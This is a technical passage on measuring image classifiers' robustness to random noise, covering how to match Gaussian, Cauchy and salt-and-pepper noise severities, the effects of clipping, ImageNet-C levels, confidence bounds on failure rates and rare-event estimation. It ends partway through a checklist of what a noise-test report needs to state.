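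Giving each noise distribution the same scale is the easiest rule to apply, but it is also the hardest to defend because the scale measures different things. It is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise but the median absolute value of Cauchy noise, so equal scales don't match any property of the two noisy images. The rule also makes heavy tails look especially harmful.

Matching the median absolute value gives the typical pixel the same amount of noise. Half of all Gaussian values lie within 0.674 standard deviations of zero, so Cauchy noise with a scale of 0.1 matches Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.148. This rule suits a tester who wants to know what outliers add to ordinary grain. The image with Cauchy noise still has more noise overall, with an RMS change of 0.233 compared with 0.148 for the Gaussian.

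Matching norms, which seems natural to anyone used to adversarial budgets, makes Cauchy noise weaker than intended once the image is clipped. Zhang and colleagues use a fixed budget of this kind in PRBench, where they define probabilistic robustness inside a ball of fixed radius around the image. One way to match norms is to rescale each draw of Cauchy noise to a fixed L2 norm, such as 5.54, the typical norm of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. A few enormous values then account for nearly the whole norm, and half of the pixel values change by less than half a brightness step. Clipping then shrinks the enormous values, so the change that reaches the classifier has only about a third of the intended norm.

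Projection onto the L-infinity ball clips every noise value at the budget. If Cauchy noise has a scale equal to the budget, half of its values end up exactly at the limit. This may still be a good test, but it no longer has much to do with rare extreme pixels.

To test whether tail shape matters, the best default is to match the RMS change after clipping. The toy classifier that separates light pictures from dark ones averages thousands of pixel values, so by the central limit theorem its failure rate depends almost entirely on the mean and variance of the clipped changes. Two kinds of noise with the same mean and variance after clipping will make it fail about equally often, even if their tails differ. If a real network still does worse under one of them, the shape of the noise is a plausible reason.

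Because the RMS change grows with the scale, the tester can find the matching scale without a formula by guessing a value, measuring the RMS change, and repeatedly halving the interval that contains the answer. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026), which simulates camera noise and film grain, uses a similar search to work back from the clipped noise in real photographs to the strength of the Gaussian noise that would have produced it. It accepts an answer only if the model predicts that at most 35% of the noise values were clipped.

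The RMS change should be measured on the actual test images, because two types of noise that match at one brightness can differ at another. On a mid-grey pixel, Cauchy noise with a scale of 0.016 causes the same RMS change as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a black pixel, where clipping removes all negative noise, the RMS change is 0.10 for the Cauchy noise but only 0.07 for the Gaussian.

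Many papers report the same quantity as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared change}),$$

in decibels, so an RMS change of 0.10 gives 20 dB and one of 0.233 gives 12.6 dB. Lower values mean more noise.

Corruptions with equal PSNR can differ in difficulty. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) introduced six corruptions that imitate sensor and transmission faults, and set their levels before testing any model by measuring PSNR and SSIM, a score of structural similarity between two pictures, on 500 images per dataset. The target PSNR was near 25 dB for the mildest level and near 12 to 14 dB for the harshest, in line with an established benchmark. At the harshest level, the new corruptions were still often harder than the benchmark's. The paper concludes that severity levels are comparable within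 one type of corruption but not across types.

The L2 norm has the same weakness. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) compares its own Gaussian-noise version of the ImageNet photographs with the established one. At the highest severity, its images had a smaller mean L2 change than the established set (58.8 against 99.3) but reduced accuracy more.

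### Equal difficulty for people

Another approach is to set each kind of noise at the level where people find the images equally hard to recognise. This helps because a classifier is then penalised only for failing on images that a person would have recognised.

Some researchers match the severity of different kinds of noise by eye. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) took its salt-and-pepper levels of 5%, 10% and 20% from earlier work, then used preliminary experiments to choose Gaussian levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 that gave "comparable perceived degradation". On mid-grey pixels, the mildest pair also have similar RMS changes, 0.10 for the Gaussian noise and 0.11 for the salt-and-pepper, but in the strongest pair the Gaussian noise has 2.6 times the mean squared change. So matching by eye and matching by RMS give quite different tests, at least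 at high severity.

How hard a distortion is for people relative to networks also depends on the kind of distortion. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that people lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while networks lost it faster under noise. If noise and blur had been set to be equally hard for people, noise would therefore have been harder for those networks. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) measures severity on a continuous scale of visible change instead of a few fixed levels. It reports a wider gap between people and networks than earlier tests had, especially for blur, and adds that covering too little of the range biases the result. It also identifies groups of corruptions that affect people in similar ways, which could reduce the number of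 human trials needed.

Human trials are expensive, so a tester may prefer a formula that predicts what people see. PSNR is a poor candidate. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues, 2020) compared several metrics with human rankings of image compression methods. PSNR should rise with quality, but its rank correlation with the human rankings was −0.14. The paper's own metric, PIM, learns from consecutive video frames without human ratings. It measures distance, so it should fall as quality rises, and its correlation was −0.86. The paper also used PIM to express other corruptions as equivalent amounts of Gaussian noise, which is close to what a tester needs here. However, the rankings covered compression artefacts rather than random noise, so they don't show how well PIM would match Cauchy noise with Gaussian.

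Using people as the standard for matching noise levels is sensible when the classifier replaces a human observer. It is less useful for isolating the effect of the tails, because the matched levels then depend on human vision as well as on the noise.

### What clipping does to the noise

Clipping limits the change in each pixel value to an interval of width 1, so all noise becomes sub-Gaussian, with a variance proxy of 1/4 once its mean is subtracted. A heavy tail remains only as saturated pixels. On a mid-grey image, clipped Cauchy noise with a scale of 0.1 turns 12.6% of the pixels black or white, as salt-and-pepper noise does, and adds milder noise to the rest.

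Yuan and colleagues liken clipping to truncating the distribution. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because truncation discards extreme draws, whereas clipping moves them to the limit. If the tester redrew every Cauchy value that took the mid-grey pixel out of range, the RMS change would be 0.16, compared with 0.23 under clipping.

Clipping also shifts the average brightness. The mean of the clipped pixel is the integral of the chance that it exceeds each level $u$ between 0 and 1. For noise $N$ that is symmetric about zero,

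$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{clip}(x+N)] = \int_0^1 \Pr(x+N>u)\,du = x + \int_x^{1-x} \Pr(N>t)\,dt.$$

The last integral is the shift. It lightens dark pixels, darkens bright ones and is zero at mid-grey. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, black rises to an average of 0.04, about ten brightness steps. With Cauchy noise of scale 0.1, it rises to 0.105, about 27 steps. White falls by the same amounts, so the average difference between black and white shrinks from 1 to 0.92 under Gaussian noise and to 0.79 under Cauchy noise.

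Differentiating the formula gives a simple rule for local contrast:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{clip}(x+N)] = 1 - \Pr(N>x) - \Pr(N>1-x).$$

The right side is the probability that the noisy pixel stays inside the valid range. Clipping therefore reduces the average contrast between two neighbouring areas of nearly equal brightness by the share of draws it cuts off. Near mid-grey the loss is 12.6% for the Cauchy noise and practically nothing for the Gaussian. Close to black it is about half for any moderate symmetric noise. A classifier that fails under clipped Cauchy noise may be reacting partly to reduced contrast rather than to isolated spikes. A tester can check this by running the classifier on clean images faded to the same average values, with no noise added.

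In ordinary photographs, the shift occurs only in the deepest shadows. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* reports that, at typical noise levels, half of the noise values are clipped at brightness level 0 on the 8-bit scale but only a few at level 7. Large effects on mid-tones occur in severe stress tests.

Whether the tester clips the image can change the results considerably. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) describes a network that removes Gaussian noise from pictures and was trained and tested with clipping. When its developers tested the same network without clipping, its scores fell by 0.28, 0.71 and 2.23 dB at noise standard deviations of 15, 25 and 50 brightness steps. Some of that loss may come from input values that were absent from its training. The developers treated a lead of 0.10 to 0.15 dB as a tie with an older method, whose scores almost certainly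 came from unclipped noise.

As the noise scale grows, clipping makes all symmetric continuous noise look alike. In the limit, each pixel value becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the picture disappears. Large nominal settings are therefore hard to interpret. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), a study of models that process both pictures and text, uses Gaussian noise with standard deviations up to 3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and salt-and-pepper noise on up to 50% of pixels. After clipping, a standard deviation of 3 would saturate 87% of mid-grey pixels, so the top settings of the two kinds of noise differ greatly in severity.

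### Parameter traps

Two papers can print the same number and mean different noise. The trap most specific to heavy tails concerns alpha-stable software. The function `levy_stable` in SciPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, uses the characteristic function given earlier, $e^{-|ct|^\alpha}$, which at $\alpha = 2$ is $e^{-c^2t^2}$. A Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ has the characteristic function $e^{-\sigma^2t^2/2}$, so

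$$\sigma = \sqrt{2}\,c.$$

Alpha-stable noise with $\alpha = 2$ and scale 0.1 is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.141, so it has twice the variance of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Other authors replace the scale by the dispersion $\gamma = c^\alpha$, which gives the characteristic function $e^{-\gamma|t|^\alpha}$. The scale and dispersion are equal only for Cauchy noise or when both are 1. Yuan and colleagues define their noise by its dispersion but draw it with `levy_stable`, which takes a scale. Their settings for the MNIST handwritten digits run from 0.035 to 0.35, which are 0.05 and 0.5 divided by $\sqrt{2}$. This suggests that they entered the values as SciPy scales and chose them to give round standard deviations in the Gaussian case.

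One of their illustrations uses the value 0.283. If this is a scale, Gaussian noise ($\alpha = 2$) has a standard deviation of 0.40, and noise with $\alpha = 0.5$ saturates about 45% of mid-grey pixels. If it is a dispersion, the standard deviation is 0.75 and about 27% of those pixels saturate. Anyone who repeats the experiment from the formula alone would therefore make the Gaussian noise much stronger and the most heavy-tailed noise weaker.

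They stopped at $\alpha = 0.5$ because smaller values clipped about a third of the pixel values in their images, which they thought made the results unreliable. The concern is reasonable, but the clipped share also depends on the scale. Cauchy noise ($\alpha = 1$) with a scale of 0.289, which is within their range for both image datasets, also clips a third of mid-grey pixels. Symmetric noise is negative half the time, so it clips about half of all black pixels at any $\alpha$, and most of an MNIST image is black. A limit on the share of clipped pixels would be a better rule than a minimum $\alpha$.

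The order of operations also matters, even for Gaussian noise. For most networks, the software first normalises the picture by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, which is usually about 0.23 for ImageNet networks. Noise of 0.1 added after normalisation is therefore only 0.023 on the original scale, or about 6 brightness steps instead of 25. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 after normalisation would also be a mistake, because normalised values usually extend well beyond that range. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a new network design, sets out a clear order: scale the picture to between 0 and 1, add the noise, clip, round to 8 bits and only then normalise.

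### The ImageNet-C levels

The established scale for noise severity comes from ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of corrupted images, which has five levels for each corruption. CIFAR-10-C is a version with smaller images. The table gives the settings from yamle, a software library that includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code. Impulse noise here is salt-and-pepper noise applied separately to each red, green or blue value.

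| Severity | Gaussian standard deviation, ImageNet-C | Impulse noise, ImageNet-C | Gaussian standard deviation, CIFAR-10-C | Impulse noise, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 3% | 0.04 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 6% | 0.06 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 9% | 0.08 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 17% | 0.09 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 27% | 0.10 | 7% |

"Severity 5" clearly means something different for each dataset. The harshest Gaussian level for CIFAR-10 falls between the two mildest for ImageNet.

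Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the levels to cover a wide range, from "negligible to pulverizing", and did not match them across kinds of noise. On mid-grey pixels, the Gaussian and impulse noise in ImageNet-C have similar RMS changes at severities 1 and 2. By severity 5, the change after clipping is larger for Gaussian noise (0.32) than for impulse noise (0.26). In CIFAR-10-C, impulse noise is stronger at every level, and at severity 5 its mean squared change is 1.75 times that of Gaussian noise. A researcher who compared the two kinds of noise at severity 5 could therefore reach opposite conclusions on the two datasets without any difference in how networks respond to tails.

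The benchmark deals with unequal difficulty afterwards. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error divides the classifier's total by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

A standard ResNet-50's error rate is 80% of AlexNet's for Gaussian noise and 83% for impulse noise. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate makes results for different corruptions comparable when ranking networks. The ratios cannot show which noise is inherently harder, because AlexNet may be unusually weak against one of them, which would lower the ratio for that noise.

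The nominal level can also overstate the noise that reaches the classifier. At severity 5, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 would have an L2 norm of about 147 on a 224 by 224 pixel image. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* reports a mean of 99.3, which is a third lower. Clipping explains most of the difference, but on images of that size it could not bring the norm below about 103. The rest probably comes from light JPEG compression, which the benchmark applies to all its files and which smooths out some of the colour noise.

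The top level may be too harsh for some purposes. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering the internal representations of image models, omits that level because the noise often hides the object. If a person can't tell what is in the picture, the classifier is not much at fault for a wrong answer. *SwordBench* also finds that the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, drops visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of photons. *ConwayNet* adds four levels beyond the top one, up to a Gaussian standard deviation of 1.2, where about two thirds of mid-grey pixels are clipped to black or white.

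### An unmatched comparison

The comparison in *HOLE*, from December 2025, shows how easily severity and tail shape can be confused. As described earlier, salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of pixels harmed a ResNet-50 far more than Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, also did worse under the salt-and-pepper noise, with 62.0% accuracy compared with 91.5% under the Gaussian. *HOLE* stresses that the salt-and-pepper noise did this "despite affecting only 10% of pixels", and suggests that sudden high-contrast changes are particularly disruptive.

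The share of pixels affected is a poor measure of strength. If noise replaces a value $x$ by 0 or 1 with probability $p/2$ each, the mean squared change is

$$\frac{p}{2}\big(x^2 + (1-x)^2\big) \ge \frac{p}{4}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the salt-and-pepper noise has a mean squared change of 0.025 on mid-grey pixels and 0.05 on black or white ones. The Gaussian noise has a mean squared change of 0.01 on mid-grey pixels, and clipping halves that on black or white ones. The salt-and-pepper noise was therefore 2.5 times as strong on mid-grey pixels and 10 times as strong on black or white ones. To match the Gaussian noise after clipping, $p$ should have been between 1% and 4%, depending on the pixels' brightness. The 10% setting is also above the harshest impulse noise level in CIFAR-10-C, while the Gaussian setting equals the harshest Gaussian level.

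The ResNet-50 scored exactly 10.0% under both salt-and-pepper and Poisson noise. Poisson noise is not heavy-tailed, so a drop to 10% is not evidence of heavy tails. The test set had 200 pictures, 20 from each class, and a network that gave every picture the same label would score exactly 10%. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* similarly found that networks sorted heavily distorted pictures into mostly one or two classes. Once accuracy has fallen this low, it no longer indicates how much stronger the noise was than needed to cause the drop.

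A second experiment in *HOLE* also raises doubts about the Gaussian figure. The same vision transformer scored 68.3% on the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, where the standard deviation is also 0.10. It had scored 91.5% in the first experiment, and with 200 pictures, chance accounts for only a few points of the 23-point gap. The noisy pictures in CIFAR-10-C are 32 by 32 pixels and must be enlarged to 224 by 224 for the transformer, which spreads each noisy value over a patch about seven pixels wide. The first experiment may have added noise after enlarging the pictures, which would make the noise much finer and easier to average out, or after normalisation, which would make it weaker. Either could explain the gap, which is nearly as large as the 29.5-point gap between the transformer's scores on Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise.

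## Estimating the failure rate and reporting it

After choosing the noise and its severity, the tester runs the classifier on $m$ images with $n$ noise draws each. If the classifier fails on $k_i$ of the draws for image $i$, the estimated failure rate for that image is $\hat p_i = k_i/n$. When comparing two classifiers, it is best to test both on the same noisy images so that neither benefits from luckier draws.

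Each draw either fails or doesn't, so the number of failures in $n$ independent draws for one image follows a binomial distribution. This holds for any noise distribution, including heavy-tailed ones, because even a Cauchy value thousands of times the scale can add at most one failure to the count.

Averages of the loss are less safe than the failure rate. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), for example, also uses the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst few per cent of draws. Unclipped Cauchy noise can make this average infinite if the network's scores grow in proportion to its input, but clipping the noisy image keeps it finite.

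### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

If a classifier fails on 3 of 1,000 draws, the usual formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.04% to 0.64%, which includes impossible negative rates. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this and runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the probability of 3 or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the probability of 3 or more failures is 2.5%.

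If there are no failures at all, the upper bound is easy to derive. With a true failure rate $p$, the chance of $n$ draws without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of n independent noise draws causes a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no failures in 1,000 draws, the bound is about 0.3%, and bounding the rate by one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure.

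Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, derive a similar result from optimisation theory. If no draw fails and

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\Big),$$

then the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. (Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are probabilities, not a budget and a perturbation.) For a rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, their condition asks for 7,992 draws, while the binomial calculation needs only 2,995. Both work for any noise distribution and any network.

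They also search for the widest noise that a classifier tolerates by repeating the test at different widths. Each repetition adds another chance of a false pass, so after 20 steps the guaranteed confidence falls to $1-20\delta$. With their choice of $\delta = 10^{-5}$ this is still 99.98%, but at 95% confidence per step it would be zero.

If 1,000 images each survive $n$ draws, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is $3/n$ for any one image, but about $9.9/n$ for all of them at once. The average failure rate $\bar p$ over $m$ images has a much tighter bound. The chance of no failures is at most $e^{-nm\bar p}$, so the upper bound on $\bar p$ at the same confidence is $3/(nm)$. For 1,000 images, 3,000 draws each are enough to bound the average by one in a million.

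This last bound is only for the images tested. If the tester wants to generalise to new images, the variance of the average has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{mn}.$$

More noise draws per image reduce only the error from the random noise, not the error from sampling images. Suppose a classifier always fails on 1% of images and never fails on the rest. With 1,000 images and 100 draws each, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. Treating the results as 100,000 independent trials would give 0.031, which is ten times too small. Only more images would reduce the standard error here.

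### Two summaries

The first standard summary is average probabilistic robustness, the mean of $1-p_i$ over the images. The second is ProbAcc, which *Probabilistically Robust Learning* proposed. It is the share of images whose failure rate is no higher than a tolerance $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}[\,p_i \le \rho\,].$$

A classifier that fails on 1% of draws for every image has an average robustness of 99%, and so does one that fails on every draw for 1% of images and never on the others. At a tolerance of 0.5%, ProbAcc is 0% for the first classifier and 99% for the second. ProbAcc is not enough by itself either, because it counts an image misclassified on 0.6% of draws the same as one misclassified on every draw.

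The two summaries can rank real networks differently. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, under uniform noise of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training labelled 91.3% of noisy images correctly on average, and one trained on PGD attacks labelled 84.2% correctly. But ProbAcc at a tolerance of 1% was 79.2% for the ordinary network and 82.3% for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network made fewer errors, but they were spread over more images.

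Both that paper and PRBench (Zhang and colleagues) use 100 draws per image, which is very few for a tolerance of 1%. An image passes if at most one draw fails. An image with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5% would be rejected 9% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a single image's failure rate is below 1% takes at least 299 draws without a failure.

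A third quantity, the chance that at least one of $T$ draws fails, is easily confused with the failure rate. For independent draws it is

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

An image that fails on 0.1% of draws has an 86% chance of failing at least once in $T = 2{,}000$ draws. This chance is the relevant number if a single mistake in a long series is unacceptable, but it can't be compared between papers that use different values of $T$. It also has to be calculated for each image before averaging. In the example with an average failure rate of 1%, the average chance of at least one failure in 100 draws is 63% if every image fails equally often, but 1% if 1% of the images fail on every draw and the rest never fail.

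### Which images to count

Some images are misclassified before any noise is added. The tester can count them as failures, leave them out, or count a noise draw as a failure only if it changes the classifier's original answer. Under the third rule, a classifier that gives the same wrong answer on every draw has a failure rate of zero for that image.

Zhang and colleagues leave these images out. They report that the code for *Probabilistically Robust Learning* included them when calculating ProbAcc, and they treat this as an inconsistency to correct, arguing that being "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness. That is a good objection to the third rule, but the published definition of ProbAcc compares each answer with the true label, so an image that stays wrong counts as a failure. The published CIFAR-10 figures fit this reading, since no network's ProbAcc is higher than its accuracy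 on clean images. The correction therefore changes ProbAcc from a measure of accuracy and robustness combined to a measure of robustness alone.

Scoring all test images instead of only the correctly classified ones can reverse the ranking of two networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PRBench reports a ProbAcc of 89.8% with ordinary training and 98.0% with PGD training, at a tolerance of 1%. Multiplying by the clean accuracies, 94.9% and 83.8%, gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and that pass the noise test. This share is 85.2% for ordinary training and 82.2% for PGD training.

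Leaving out misclassified images also means testing each classifier on a different set. This may remove many of the hardest images from a less accurate classifier's set and make that classifier look more robust. If a report gives clean accuracy and the counting rule, readers can convert between the first two versions. To compare robustness directly, the tester can use only images that both classifiers get right.

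### Rare failures

Plain sampling becomes expensive when failures are rare. A standard error of 10% of the failure rate takes about $100/p$ draws, or 100 million for a rate of one in a million. Multilevel splitting reduces the cost by breaking one rare event into a series of common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, apply it to classifiers with a score that measures how close each noisy image is to failing:

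$$s(\delta) = \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta).$$

The score is negative while the correct class leads and reaches zero at the decision boundary. The method then works as follows.

1. Draw $N$ perturbations from the noise distribution and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that only the top tenth of the scores reach, and discard the other perturbations.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ perturbations again.
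4. Change each copy in $M$ small random steps. Reject any step that takes the score below the level, and accept or reject the others by a rule that preserves the original noise distribution above it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If each of five rounds keeps a tenth of the perturbations, and 30% of the perturbations in the last round cause an error, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^5 \times 0.3$, or 3 in a million. The random steps in the fourth stage are a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Without them, the set would soon consist of copies of a few perturbations kept in the early rounds.

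When no failure exists, the level would rise forever without reaching zero, so Webb and colleagues stop and report a failure rate of zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A reported zero means only that the estimate is below that minimum.

The first test of the method used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties, 172 were known to have violations. Splitting found violations of all 172, whereas plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest. On image classifiers, the estimates from splitting agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to check. Similarly accurate estimates took more random steps on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which has smaller images.

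Splitting saves more runs of the network when failures are rarer. With the paper's main settings, $N = 10{,}000$ and $M = 1{,}000$, each level uses 10 million runs. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes six levels, or 60 million runs, which is not much better than plain sampling. At one in a trillion, splitting needs about 120 million runs and plain sampling needs 100 trillion.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a version called Last Particle that needs less computation. Each round removes only the perturbation with the lowest score and replaces it with a changed copy of another. In the ideal case, the number of rounds needed to reach a failure follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/p)$. The tester can therefore choose a critical failure rate $p_c$ and calculate how many rounds without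 a failure are enough to conclude that the true rate is lower. With $N = 2$, $p_c = 10^{-10}$ and a 1% chance of a false pass, 64 rounds are enough. At about 50 steps per round, this takes about 3,200 runs of the network, compared with 46 billion plain draws for the same confidence.

Such a small $N$ is enough to decide pass or fail but not to measure the failure rate. At a true rate of $10^{-10}$, ordinary variation in the number of rounds changes the estimate by a factor of about 100.

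On 100 ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, the method gave a failure rate below $10^{-15}$ for 81% of them under uniform noise of up to 0.02, using about 1,500 runs per picture. These results need caution because the error guarantee holds only in the limit of many random steps. This experiment used 20 per round in a space of about 150,000 dimensions, so a new perturbation may still be very similar to the one it was copied from.

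A test on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions also gives reason for doubt. Last Particle passed the networks in nine cases where an exact verification method had found violations. Tit and colleagues attribute this to a critical rate, $10^{-50}$, that was too high. But these networks have five inputs, so a roughly cubic region with that probability would span a ten-billionth of each input's permitted range. It seems at least as likely that the random steps failed to reach the violations.

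Heavy tails do not prevent splitting, but they make the choice of steps more important. Steps small enough for typical Cauchy values would take very long to explore the tails. Tit and colleagues instead take steps in a space of standard Gaussian values and transform the results into the desired noise. They give the transformations for Gaussian and uniform noise. For independent Cauchy noise of scale $c$, the same method gives

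$$\delta_i = c\,\tan\!\big(\pi(\Phi(G_i) - \tfrac12)\big),$$

where $G_i$ is a standard Gaussian value and $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function. The tester then adds $\delta_i$ to the image and clips as usual.

Importance sampling is more sensitive to tails. It draws from a different distribution that produces failures more often, then weights the results to correct for this (Mangal, Nori and Orso, *Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2019). The weight is the ratio of the original density to the new one. If the original noise is Cauchy and the replacement is Gaussian, this ratio has no upper limit, and a few enormous weights can dominate the estimate. Importance sampling also scales poorly to many dimensions, which is why Webb and colleagues avoid it.

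Newer estimators are designed to use fewer runs. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses the network's gradients, which the methods above do not use. *SCARCE* (2026) compares its estimates on MNIST with those from a million plain draws per image. This is a good check for fairly common failures, but a million draws without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in a million.

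However it is estimated, a failure rate of $10^{-15}$ under uniform noise is little help in predicting how often a classifier will fail with a camera that produces some other kind of noise once in a million pictures.

### Bounds without sampling

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from the network's weights. Their method starts from existing techniques for proving worst-case robustness, which find a linear function that never exceeds the correct class's lead over a wrong class $t$ within a given L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$:

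$$f_y(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \mu + \sum_i A_i\delta_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the value of the linear bound on the clean image. If the $\delta_i$ are independent, symmetric about zero and between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, each term $A_i\delta_i$ is sub-Gaussian with a variance proxy of $A_i^2\varepsilon^2$. The proxies of independent terms add up, so the sub-Gaussian tail bound gives

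$$\Pr[\text{class } t \text{ wins}] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\varepsilon^2\sum_i A_i^2}\right) \quad\text{for } \mu > 0.$$

Adding the bounds for all wrong classes gives a bound on the failure rate. Unlike an estimate from draws, it has no sampling error.

However, the bound can be very loose. For a small MNIST network, accepting a failure rate of 0.01% increased the provable budget by 79%, from 0.027 to 0.049. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the increase was only 11%, to 0.0021, or about half a brightness step. Anderson and Sojoudi found that plain sampling could support budgets about 7 to 44 times as large on MNIST networks of one common type. They argue that PROVEN's budgets are smaller because it uses linear bounds, which must hold even for the worst perturbation in the budget. They considered only one randomly chosen wrong class per image, so the budgets for keeping the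 correct label against every class could be smaller.

PROVEN cannot handle unbounded heavy-tailed noise. Clipping bounds the noise but makes it asymmetric for most pixels, and the linear bounds would have to cover almost the entire range of possible images. Even the Gaussian version is not a strict guarantee, because the noise can exceed the budget. PROVEN permits a standard deviation of up to a third of the budget. At that maximum, at least one of the 784 independent noise values in an MNIST image exceeds the budget in 88% of draws, and the linear bounds may not hold for those draws.

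### Failure against severity

Testing at several severities gives a curve, which is much more informative than a single failure rate. It can also show whether the ranking of two classifiers reverses as the noise grows. In PRBench, counting initially misclassified images as failures, the ResNet-18 with ordinary training classified 92.6% of draws correctly under uniform noise of up to 0.03, and the PGD-trained one 83.5%. At 0.08, the figures were 72.3% and 82.1%, so a test at either level alone would have missed the reversal.

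*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) plots an upper bound on the error instead of a failure rate. For each severity $\sigma$, Levene and Harris apply Gaussian noise many times and find the level that the error stays below in 95% of repetitions. They then divide that level by the error without noise. For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They express $\sigma$ as a fraction of each input's own standard deviation, so their values cannot be compared with noise levels on the pixel scale.

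They fit each curve with a Gompertz function, an asymmetric S-shape:

$$f(\sigma) = d + (a-d)\exp\!\big(-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}\big),$$

where $d$ and $a$ are the lower and upper limits, $b$ controls the steepness and $c$ is the point of fastest growth. The error rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off once noise dominates. For an MNIST network with noise on every pixel, the fit was almost perfect ($R^2 = 0.999$), and the error bound reached twice the noise-free error at $\sigma = 0.15$.

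Dividing by the noise-free error makes accurate networks look fragile. The MNIST network's Brier score was 0.014 without noise. Doubling it would give only 0.028, about a quarter of the heart-disease network's noise-free score of 0.106.

Their overall robustness index is harder to interpret. It rescales each curve from its own limits to the range 0 to 1, then measures how often one curve lies below another. By this index, their model of cancer deaths is the most robust of five, although its error doubled at $\sigma = 0.055$, a lower noise level than for any other model. The heart-disease network came fourth, although its error never doubled in the range tested. The curves are useful, but they should be compared without rescaling. Levene and Harris also compare different data sets rather than classifiers on the same data. They use only Gaussian noise, so their results do not show how heavy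 tails affect the shape of the curves.

### What a report needs to state

Another tester can repeat a noise test only if the report gives at least the following:

- the exact classifier, including its weights and any resizing or normalisation of the images;
- the test images, how the tester selected them, and the classifier's accuracy on them without noise;
- the formula for the noise distribution, the meaning and value of its scale, and whether each value, pixel or image gets a separate draw;
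- the order of adding noise, clipping, rounding and normalising, with the RMS change and the share of saturated values after clipping;
- the number of draws per image, the random seed, and whether different classifiers received the same noisy images;
- the definition of a failure, and the treatment of images that were misclassified from the start;
- the average failure rate and ProbAcc at each severity, with the tolerance, and preferably the failure count for every image;
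- the method for calculating confidence intervals, and whether they cover only new draws or also new images;
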